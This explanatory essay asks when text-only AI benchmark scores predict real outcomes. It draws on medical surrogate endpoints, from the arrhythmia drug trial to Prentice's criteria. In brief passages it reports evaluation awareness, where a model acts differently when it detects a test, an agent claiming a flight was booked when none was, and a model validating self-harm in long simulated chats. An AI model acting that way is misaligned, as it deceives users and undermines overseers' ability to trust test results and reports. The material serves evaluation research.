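# Testing AI systems where they are used: when text-only evaluations predict real outcomes

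## From a model's answer to what happens in the world

A text-only evaluation gives an AI model written prompts and grades only the text it returns. Many of the scores that developers publish with a new language model come from such tests. Buyers use these scores to compare products, and regulators rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as indicators of a model's systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

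Buyers and regulators mostly care about what happens after a model gives its answer. A hospital wants patients to stay well, and a software firm wants code that works next month. The target outcome is the real-world result that people hope to learn about from an evaluation. A surrogate, a term from clinical trials, is a measure that stands in for the target outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. Researchers can measure how closely a text score follows the target outcome, but they have not often done so. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, calls the relationship between academic scores and later usefulness "relatively unmapped".

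### Prompts, answers, graders and scores

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an evaluation into tasks, trials and graders. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The grader may be a short program that compares the answer with a key, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. Programs are fast and cheap but tend to reject good answers that come in an unexpected form. Model graders handle free text better, but somebody has to check them against human experts.

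*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task plus a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one of its examples, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. Suppose a similar item asks how many loaves a baker sells in total if she sells 12 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. The model writes some working that ends in 36. A program extracts that number and records a 1 if it matches the answer key or a 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average over all the items. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

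Safety tests work the same way but use a different marking scheme. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model that Fable 5.2 has since succeeded. A system card is the report of test results that accompanies a model. Testers send the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and count the share of replies that do not help with the harm. Refusals and safe redirections both count as harmless. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without any product instructions. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failures were replies about illegal drugs that discouraged use but still included some procedural detail.

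On its own, such a score supports a fairly narrow conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that are sufficient for treating it as an estimate of performance on new questions of the same kind: the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one population, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 items and a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. With 10,000 items it falls to about a third of a point, but the extra questions don't make the test any more like real use of the model.

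### The chain from score to outcome

Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes lisinopril and a diuretic (a "water tablet") for high blood pressure, and her knee hurts. Taking ibuprofen daily with these two drugs can injure the kidneys, so she ought to avoid it and ask about alternatives. Her clinic offers a health assistant that runs on a language model. The target outcome is that in six months her kidneys are healthy and her knee pain is bearable. The developer's test suite includes an exam question about this drug combination, and the model answers it correctly. Six links connect that correct answer to the target outcome.

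First, the test prompt has to resemble the real request. The exam question gives the patient's age, names both drugs and offers four painkillers to choose from, but the woman types "knee bad again, ok to take ibuprofen every day?"

Then the model has to behave in the clinic as it did in the test. The developer probably sent the exam question through the API, the direct programming connection to the model. The clinic's product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), earlier conversations and perhaps a search tool. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write this as B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour B depends on the model M, the scaffolding S around it and the context C of users, tasks and oversight. They imagine two clinical products that use the same model. One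 passes the patient's question to the model unchanged, while the other makes the model ask about history, medicines and allergies first. Testing M alone would not reveal this difference, although the woman's tablets are likely to come up only in the second product. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

The product built around a model can measurably affect its benchmark scores, even when the prompts are identical. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems, once through the API and once through the public chat website. The API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts to the API requests barely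 changed this gap, so outside testers could not reproduce the website's behaviour with the controls available to them.

The third link is between the model's words and its actions. Suppose the assistant replies that it has asked the clinic for a kidney blood test. A grader that reads only the reply would give full marks even if the clinic's system contains no request. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Graders can also fail a model that achieved a good result. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the simulated customer a better result, but it "failed" the test as written.

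The outcome then depends on the woman herself, who has to supply the facts and understand the reply. She has not mentioned her blood pressure tablets because she sees no connection between them and her knee. If the assistant asks, she may remember only one of them. If it then correctly tells her to avoid ibuprofen, she may buy naproxen, which carries the same risk. Text tests seldom cover the user's part in the exchange. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders review eleven alignment benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks gave credit for helping the user check what the model had written.

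The fifth link is that an organisation, in this case the clinic, has to use the result. The request for a blood test goes to an inbox, where someone with the authority to order the test has to read it. If forty such messages arrive every day and most are trivial, the nurses may well stop opening them.

Finally, the effect has to last. By spring, the woman's knee might be worse, she might have half forgotten the warning, and the supermarket might be selling ibuprofen at a discount. Or she might now take every question to the assistant and no longer talk to the pharmacist, who could have seen her full prescription.

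If each of the six links held nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, all six would hold in 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the testing theorist Michael Kane, in which the steps of an inference are spans of a bridge and a single failing span may invalidate the conclusion. A broken link undermines the inference from the score to the outcome, but the outcome may still be fine. A pharmacist may catch what the assistant missed, and many people take this combination without harm.

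### Level gaps, ranking disagreements and sign reversals

Text scores can differ from real results in more than one way, and the consequences differ too. In a level gap, the text score is higher or lower than the result in use. In a ranking disagreement, the text test and real use rank systems or cases differently. In a sign reversal, the text score improves while the target outcome gets worse, or the other way round. The invented numbers below compare exam scores with the share of patients who avoid risky painkillers for six months.

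| Divergence | Systems compared | Text score | Good outcome in use | Effect of choosing the higher text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gap only | Model A / Model B | 90% / 75% | 60% / 50% | The clinic gets the better model |
| Ranking disagreement | Model A / Model B | 90% / 75% | 54% / 60% | The clinic gets the worse model |
| Sign reversal | Old version / update | 75% / 90% | 60% / 45% | The update leaves patients worse off |

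In the first row, the exam badly overstates how well both models do, but a clinic that picks the higher scorer still picks the better model, because losses along the chain reduce both results by the same proportion. The outcome is the text score times a carry-through factor *k*, and *k* is two thirds for both A and B, so their order cannot change. Forgetful patients and overfull inboxes often have this effect, since they are the same whichever model the clinic buys.

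The order can flip when the model itself affects the later links. In the second row, *k* is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because A writes long, complete replies that please a grader but that patients stop reading halfway through. B overtakes A whenever B's *k* divided by A's is greater than A's score divided by B's, which is 90/75, or 1.2. A sign reversal between two versions is arithmetically a ranking disagreement too, but it needs its own name because it concerns the direction of change, and a team that keeps working to raise the score may keep making the outcome worse.

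A level gap does matter when the decision is whether to use any model at all. If the clinic's existing telephone line gets 70% of patients to avoid the risky drugs, both models in the first row would do worse than the line, but their exam scores of 90% and 75% don't show this.

The classic case of models' scores changing while their ranking holds comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) concludes from findings like these that rankings are stable and specific accuracy figures are "essentially meaningless".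 That goes too far, because the figures matter to anyone with a threshold to meet. It may also be too optimistic about rankings, since the ImageNet study changed only the photographs and none of the later steps between a model's answer and what happens in the world.

The evidence for language models is less reassuring. Wang and colleagues compared how their seven systems ranked through the API and on the chat websites, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over nine benchmarks was 0.52. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% on the website. Much of the reordering was among systems with nearly equal scores, where it matters least. The correlation was 0.11 on a general-knowledge exam where all the systems scored between about 92%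 and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder factual test with scores from about 12% to 63%. The researchers could not confirm that each company served the same version of its model in both places, so some of the difference may come from different model versions.

The ranking by harmless response rate also reverses. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the older Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. With the system prompt from claude.ai, the company's consumer website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. Both gaps are larger than the stated margins of error. A buyer who wanted the safer consumer chatbot and looked only at the scores without a system prompt would have chosen the wrong model, at least by Anthropic's own measure. Still, these comparisons bear only on the second link of the chain, since they compare graded texts and don't measure outcomes for patients or customers.

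### Three kinds of test

A test can cover more links when it includes more of the deployment context. This context is everything around the model in real use, including users and their histories, tools, staff, rules and time. A text-only evaluation includes almost none of it. Simulated-context testing recreates parts of it, for example with replayed conversations, mock tools or a simulated user (a language model playing the part of a person).

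Anthropic's self-harm tests show that simulating longer conversations can expose weaknesses in a model. On single messages that might signal risk, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time. For longer conversations, policy experts wrote a persona with goals and tactics, and another Claude model played that user turn by turn. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of these conversations, with a margin of 14 points either way. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second test is harder by design and one bad turn fails the whole conversation. But the second test found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, which the single-message test had barely revealed. Anthropic changed the instructions on claude.ai before launch, and the model behaved appropriately in 94% of the conversations tested there.

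In-context testing means testing a system where it is used. (It is unrelated to "in-context learning", a way of prompting models.) Its strongest form is the randomised trial. The clinic would take, say, 1,000 patients, give the assistant to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' kidney tests after six months. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the assistant caused it.

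Even a trial can measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the skill the researchers care about. If the clinic graded patients' written plans for their knees but never tested their blood, it would still be measuring only a surrogate, even with real patients. Trials are also slow, and a developer could replace the model during a six-month trial.

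### Predictive and ecological validity

Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for the degree to which a test score forecasts a later, separately measured result. To establish the predictive validity of the painkiller exam, researchers would need the exam scores of several models and the kidney results of the patients who used each model.

Ecological validity is the degree to which test findings carry over to real use. Wang and colleagues divide it into the content given to the model, the task, and the context of the exchange. The painkiller exam is weak on all three because the model reads a tidy case history and picks from four options, with no patient involved.

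An artificial test can predict real outcomes better than a realistic one. If exam marks ranked health assistants in the same order as their patients' kidney results, the exam would be a good predictor of that order, and a lifelike simulation might do worse. Repeating the exam isn't enough to show that it predicts outcomes, since, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while under-covering what it is supposed to measure. Stronger claims also need more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves olympiad maths problems, which is good evidence that it can answer textbook algebra questions but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, a model's pass on the painkiller exam is weak evidence that the clinic's patients will be safer.

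## How medicine checks whether a surrogate can stand in for an outcome

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine has checked surrogates against outcomes for decades, and its best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Cardiologists knew these beats were a risk factor for sudden death and had drugs that suppressed them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, because of their effect on heart rhythm. Before anyone had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives, doctors were prescribing this class of drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year for a use the FDA had not approved, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020).

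The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. It began in June 1987 at 27 centres that planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors, according to the registry entry in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 (75%) had their extra beats suppressed. Only these patients, who had all done well on the surrogate, went on to the main comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had which.

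In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on these two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final count, which was slightly larger and broke down as follows.

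| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs "tripled the death rate", which slightly overstates the final ratio of about 2.4. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs had suppressed on the recorder.

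The two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks or other non-fatal events. A trial that had recorded these as side effects but had not counted deaths would have found nothing wrong. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. They then tested moricizine in a second trial with sicker patients, and stopped that early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug, and that a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

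### How a surrogate misleads

A measure can predict well which patients will die but predict poorly whether a drug will save them. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) gave the field its slogan for this problem: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". In a later guide with Psaty, they describe the causal patterns behind the problem.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. For instance, scarred heart muscle could cause both extra beats and sudden deaths. Doctors could then use the beats to identify the patients at greatest risk, but a drug that suppressed the beats would leave the scar unchanged.

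A disease may also cause harm through several pathways, while the surrogate covers only one. This can hide a benefit as easily as a harm. Checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, often act on tumours over a long period, and early measurements of tumour size miss much of their effect.

Finally, the drug may have an effect unrelated to the surrogate, which DeMets and colleagues call an off-target effect. They use the heart drugs as their classic case of a misleading surrogate. An off-target effect seems the likely explanation there, though the investigators never identified one.

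A drug can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome if it also has a harmful off-target effect. In an invented example, 50% of patients with a disease have a marker, such as an abnormal blood test. The risk of death is 2% for patients without the marker and 8 percentage points higher for those with it. A new drug cuts the share of patients with the marker to 20%, but adds 4 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

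| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the marker | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of death without the marker | 2% | 6% |
| Risk of death with the marker | 10% | 14% |
| Overall risk of death | 6% | 7.6% |

The drug raises deaths from 6% to 7.6%, or from 60 to 76 per 1,000 patients, because its direct harm outweighs its benefit through the marker. Its effect on the marker alone would lower deaths to 3.6% (2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6). That is a reduction of 2.4 points (8 × 0.3), so any direct harm above 2.4 points makes the drug increase deaths overall. Examining the marker would not reveal the problem, because the marker does cause deaths, the drug does remove it, and in both groups the patients who have it are 8 points more likely to die than those who don't.

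Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of sign reversal the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that a surrogate could meet several of the formal definitions then available and still produce the paradox. Hormone replacement therapy was a similar case to the heart drugs. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed it would protect women after menopause. But a placebo-controlled trial of estrogen with progestin found more cardiac events among the women who took it.

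*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging in advance the risk that a surrogate will mislead. The first is whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The second is whether something else might cause both the surrogate and the outcome. The third is whether the people whose surrogate the treatment changes might be different from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

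The last possibility is easy to overlook because it requires no side effect. Suppose that in 100 patients the marker is harmless to 80 and adds 40 points of risk for the other 20. Averaged over everyone, it adds 8 points, as before. At the start, 45 of the 80 patients in the first group and 5 of the 20 in the second have the marker. The drug clears it from 40 patients in the first group but causes it in 10 in the second. The marker has again fallen from 50% of patients to 20%, but expected deaths rise from 4 to 8 in 100 because 15 of the vulnerable patients now have it, up from 5. Researchers could not detect this from average effects, however precisely they measured them. They would need to know who responds and why, which is partly why these questions call for biological judgement as well as statistics.

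### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first influential formal definition of a valid surrogate. Write S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and Z for the treatment a patient receives. S is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. As Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set it out, with f standing for a probability distribution, this means

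f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate alone exactly when it leaves the outcome alone. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice offered four conditions that researchers can check with data:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the outcome.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate is related to the outcome.
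4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment as well adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.

The fourth condition matters most, and the drug in the table above would fail it. Among patients with the marker, 10% die without the drug and 14% die with it, so knowing the treatment improves the prediction. Almost any sensible candidate meets the third condition, and the arrhythmia drugs show how little that guarantees.

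Requiring an effect on the outcome is circular. Researchers want a surrogate because they don't yet have convincing evidence about the outcome. If a trial had already shown a significant effect on deaths, regulators could approve the drug on that evidence.

*Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) demonstrates a different problem with the fourth condition, using a trial in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The treatment, interferon-α, turned out to be harmful. After a year, 47 of the 87 patients who took it had lost at least three lines on an eye chart, compared with 39 of the 103 on placebo. A possible surrogate was a loss of two lines at six months. By then 47 of the 87 and 38 of the 103 had lost that much, so the drug's effect on the early measure was nearly the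 same as its effect at a year. The early loss was also strongly related to the later loss in individual patients. Of the 85 patients with the early loss, 68 later had the one-year loss, compared with 18 of the other 105.

To check the fourth condition, Buyse and Molenberghs estimated the effect of interferon on the one-year result after adjusting for the six-month result. The odds of severe loss were 1.93 times as high on interferon before the adjustment and 1.44 times as high after it. The second figure was not significantly different from 1 (P = 0.34), but the condition requires that no effect remains, and no significance test can prove that. A small trial will often fail to detect an effect that exists. If a nonsignificant result counted as a pass, a researcher could make a surrogate more likely to pass by running a smaller study.

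*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* points out that, contrary to popular belief, a significant effect on a surrogate does not imply an effect on the outcome, even when the surrogate meets the fourth condition perfectly. Buyse and Molenberghs built an artificial dataset in which a treatment affects the surrogate but not the outcome. The surrogate has three levels, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the patients at those levels have the outcome, with or without treatment. Without treatment, 50 of 500 patients are at the lowest level, 300 in the middle and 150 at the highest. With treatment, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. The treatment moves many patients, but in both directions, and 280 of the 500 patients in each group have the outcome. This cannot happen with a two-level surrogate, for which Prentice's conditions and his definition are equivalent.

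### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Laurence Freedman and colleagues suggested replacing the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect runs through the surrogate. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β* is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β*/β.

A perfect surrogate explains all of the treatment's effect on the outcome, so β* is 0 and PE is 1. Freedman proposed accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE was above a chosen level, such as 0.5 or 0.75. In the eye trial, β is 0.66 (the logarithm of 1.93) and β* is 0.36 (the logarithm of 1.44). PE is then 0.45, so the early loss of vision explains less than half of the drug's effect on the later loss.

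The surrogate might also explain all of the treatment's effect on the outcome, since the 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained runs from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated that a trial ten times the size with the same proportions would have narrowed this to between 0.22 and 0.75. The interval is so wide because calculating the proportion involves dividing by β, the treatment's effect on the outcome. The result is close to useless unless the trial has measured that effect very precisely, and a trial that has done so has little need of a surrogate.

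PE isn't really a proportion either, because it can be above 100% or below zero. In two large ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues obtained a value of 1.34, which would literally mean that the surrogate explained 134% of the treatment's effect. In the invented example above, the drug adds 1.6 points to the risk of death overall and 4 points after adjustment for the marker, so PE is 1 − 4/1.6, or −150%. That value would still be grounds for rejecting the surrogate, but it makes no sense as a share of the drug's effect.

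Another objection is that adjusting for the surrogate in a statistical model is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment, as *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes. Patients who still have the marker while taking a drug that usually removes it may well be the sickest ones. If researchers compare them with untreated patients who have the marker, the two groups differ in more than the drug, even though treatment was originally assigned at random. The adjustment can then create an apparent direct effect or hide a real one.

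Some researchers have tried to define a good surrogate in causal terms instead. *Informed decision-making*, a 2022 review, describes the approach of Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin. They imagine two outcomes for each patient, one with the treatment and one without, and group patients by how the treatment would change their surrogate. They require a good surrogate to have "causal necessity", meaning that the treatment changes the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. The marker drug fails this test, because it adds 4 points of risk even for patients whose marker stays the same. The approach is hard to apply in practice because nobody can see both outcomes for one patient. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, even passing tests within the main causal frameworks is not enough to rule out the paradox.

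### Agreement across patients and agreement across trials

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed splitting PE into two quantities that are easier to interpret. One is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The other is the association between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94, meaning that interferon affected the early and late losses almost equally, but the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. A single trial also provides only one pair of effects, so it can't show how reliably the two effects vary together.

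With several trials they can. The method that Buyse and colleagues introduced in 2000 fits a pair of equations to each trial i:

S = aᵢ + αᵢZ + e

T = bᵢ + βᵢZ + e′

Z is 1 for patients on the new treatment and 0 for the rest. The treatment's effects in trial i are αᵢ on the surrogate and βᵢ on the outcome, and e and e′ are the remaining differences between individual patients. These equations give two measures, both running from 0 to 1. The patient-level measure is the squared correlation between e and e′, and it is high when patients who do unusually well on the surrogate also do unusually well on the outcome. The trial-level measure, in its simplest form, is the squared correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ, and it is high when trials with large effects on the surrogate also have large effects on the outcome. The fuller version also uses the surrogate's average level in each trial's control group.

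A doctor advising a patient needs the patient-level measure, which describes how well a test result today predicts that patient's future. A regulator deciding on a new drug needs the trial-level measure. Researchers often confuse the two. In trials of checkpoint inhibitors, patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't, and many took this as proof that tumour shrinkage could replace survival as the trial outcome. Ritchie and colleagues, whose review DeMets and colleagues discuss, instead compared the drugs' effects across 24 randomised trials. The correlation between effects on shrinkage and effects on survival was 0.57 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the correlation with survival was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). Squaring these correlations puts them on the same scale as the trial-level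 measure and gives about 0.32 and 0.18.

Buyse and colleagues applied their method to two diseases and reached opposite conclusions. Their cancer data came from four trials that compared two chemotherapy combinations in 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The candidate surrogate was the time until the disease progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials are too few to estimate a correlation, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two large trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 units. The patient-level measure was 0.89 and the trial-level measure was 0.94, and they accepted the surrogate. It would have failed Prentice's conditions, strictly applied, because the treatment effect on survival in the two large trials was not quite significant (P = 0.079).

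They then returned to the eye trial, this time using the number of letters patients could read and treating the trial's 36 centres as units. The patient-level measure was 0.48 and the trial-level measure was 0.69. They rejected the surrogate, even though it and the outcome were the same eye test, taken six months apart.

The ovarian figure calls for a little caution. Many of the units were tiny, the smallest having two patients. In a unit that small, one long-lived patient on the new treatment raises the estimated effects on both the surrogate and the outcome, so some of the agreement between effects across units may only reflect a link between the two measures in individual patients. A version of the model that allows for this noise gave a similar figure, 0.95, but with a standard error more than five times as large. All 50 units also compared the same two treatments, so the result is good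 evidence about those treatments but much weaker evidence about others. Buyse and colleagues argue that validation is more convincing when the trials vary. They also acknowledge that the practical gain was modest, because most patients died within a year of progression and waiting for the outcome therefore took only slightly longer.

### The surrogate threshold effect

A trial-level figure of 0.94 is better than one of 0.69, but it is hard to say how high the figure should be. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) asked a more practical question: how much must a new drug improve the surrogate before we can predict that it improves the outcome at all?

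Buyse and colleagues used a treatment's effect on progression to predict its effect on survival in two small ovarian cancer trials. For the larger one, with 274 patients, they used a model fitted only to the hospitals in the other trials. Time to progression was about 28% longer with the three-drug combination than with the two-drug one. The model predicted about 19% longer survival, and the trial found about 15%. The two figures were close, but the prediction's margin of error was wide enough to include no benefit. The same was true of the smaller trial, and of each of the six hospitals for which they reported predictions.

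The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction for the outcome excludes zero. If the predicted effect on the outcome is β̂ and the standard error of that prediction is s, the threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which

β̂ − 1.96s = 0.

Suppose past trials of a cancer treatment suggest that each month of delay in progression goes with 0.7 months of extra survival, and that the true survival gain falls within 2.8 months of the prediction 95% of the time. The threshold is then a delay of 4 months, since 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A drug that delays progression by 3 months has a predicted survival gain of 2.1 months, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.7 months to a gain of 4.9. For a 5-month delay, the range is a gain of 0.7 to 6.3 months, and a regulator could reasonably act on the surrogate. In a real trial the threshold would be somewhat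 higher, because the delay itself is only an estimate.

Doctors can compare this number with what drugs achieve. If no drug for a disease has ever delayed progression by more than two months, a surrogate with a threshold of four months is useless for approving one, however high the correlation. The number depends on the past trials being a fair guide to the new trial, which no formula can guarantee.

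### How many surrogates pass

These methods have existed for decades, but regulators have accepted many surrogates without applying them. The FDA publishes a table of surrogates that it has used, or would use, to approve drugs. According to *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that argues for tighter checks, the table has more than 200 entries and does not show how strong the evidence is for each. The memo adds that drug developers still treat the table as a list of accepted measures when they design trials.

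Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) reports the best count outside cancer, which comes from a 2024 systematic review by Joshua Wallach and colleagues. Of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases, 22 had no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Of the 15 that had one, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. So about 8% of the surrogates had the kind of support that trial-level validation is meant to supply. For most of the other 34, nobody has published the analysis, and some might do well if someone did.

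Surrogates have been the main basis for approving cancer drugs in recent decades. The memo cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. The lack of a strong correlation in the other 14 can't be attributed to missing evidence, because those studies tested for one. A weak correlation across trials can still arise when the trials are few or the drugs all have similar effects, but even so, the regulator is no better able to predict survival from the surrogate.

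Weak surrogates have led to some poor decisions. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency's statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' results in the main trials. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned, Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease after a small trial showed a slight increase in the protein dystrophin. It has since approved three similar drugs on the same measure, and according to the memo, no completed study has confirmed a benefit to patients from any of them.

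Researchers have validated other surrogates. Blood pressure is the standard example, since trials of many drugs have linked reductions in pressure to fewer strokes. In colon cancer, researchers validated "death or recurrence" as a substitute for survival when patients receive fluorouracil chemotherapy after surgery. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. That effort began in 2013 and took about 12 years, even though trials had routinely measured bone density for decades and the researchers didn't need to collect new data.

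People with HIV are more likely to die if their count of CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, falls. Yet changes in that count turned out to be of limited value for judging whether a drug prevented illness and death, as Buyse and Molenberghs recount. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, proved a much more dependable surrogate, and regulators now accept sustained suppression of the virus as grounds for approving a drug.

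### When waiting costs lives

The AIDS epidemic also produced the strongest argument for accepting surrogates before anyone has validated them, because patients were dying while researchers ran trials that counted deaths. In 1992 the FDA created its accelerated approval pathway, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that benefit.

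The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for faster drug development, argues that surrogates also affect which drugs get developed. Patents run from around the time of discovery, so a long trial leaves a company fewer years to recover its costs. The institute cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA used surrogates for 92% of approvals, with solid tumours, where the figure was 53%. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that reaching the market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Cancers differ in many ways besides their surrogates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surrogates. But the incentive is real, and the people it harms are hard to identify because the drugs they lack were never developed.

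Whether to accept an uncertain surrogate depends a good deal on whether a trial that counts deaths follows on time. For example, a new drug might improve the surrogate for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year, with a 70% chance of preventing 2,000 deaths a year and a 30% chance of causing 2,000. Waiting three years for the trial would mean 6,000 more deaths if the drug works and 6,000 fewer if it is harmful. Early approval therefore saves 2,400 lives on average (0.7 × 6,000 − 0.3 × 6,000), provided that the trial still goes ahead and reports on time. If nobody finishes the trial for ten years, a harmful drug would kill 20,000 people, and early approval would lead to 1,800 more deaths on average (0.3 × 20,000 − 0.7 × 6,000).

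The delay in the second case is plausible, because a company that already sells a drug has little reason to run a trial that might end the sales. The Institute for Progress, though enthusiastic about surrogates, reports that cancer drugs usually stay on the market even when later studies fail to show longer survival. It concludes that regulators demand too much of new surrogates and too little of old ones, and the twelve years spent on bone density strongly support this view.

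### From one drug class to the next

Researchers validate a surrogate for a particular outcome and treatment. Prentice's definition involves all three, and Buyse and Molenberghs conclude from this that a surrogate can replace an outcome only for the effect of a specific treatment, unless the two measures are practically the same. DeMets and colleagues say that validation is specific to a drug or a class of drugs, and may not hold even for another drug in the same class. They also advise caution in applying a validation in adults to children.

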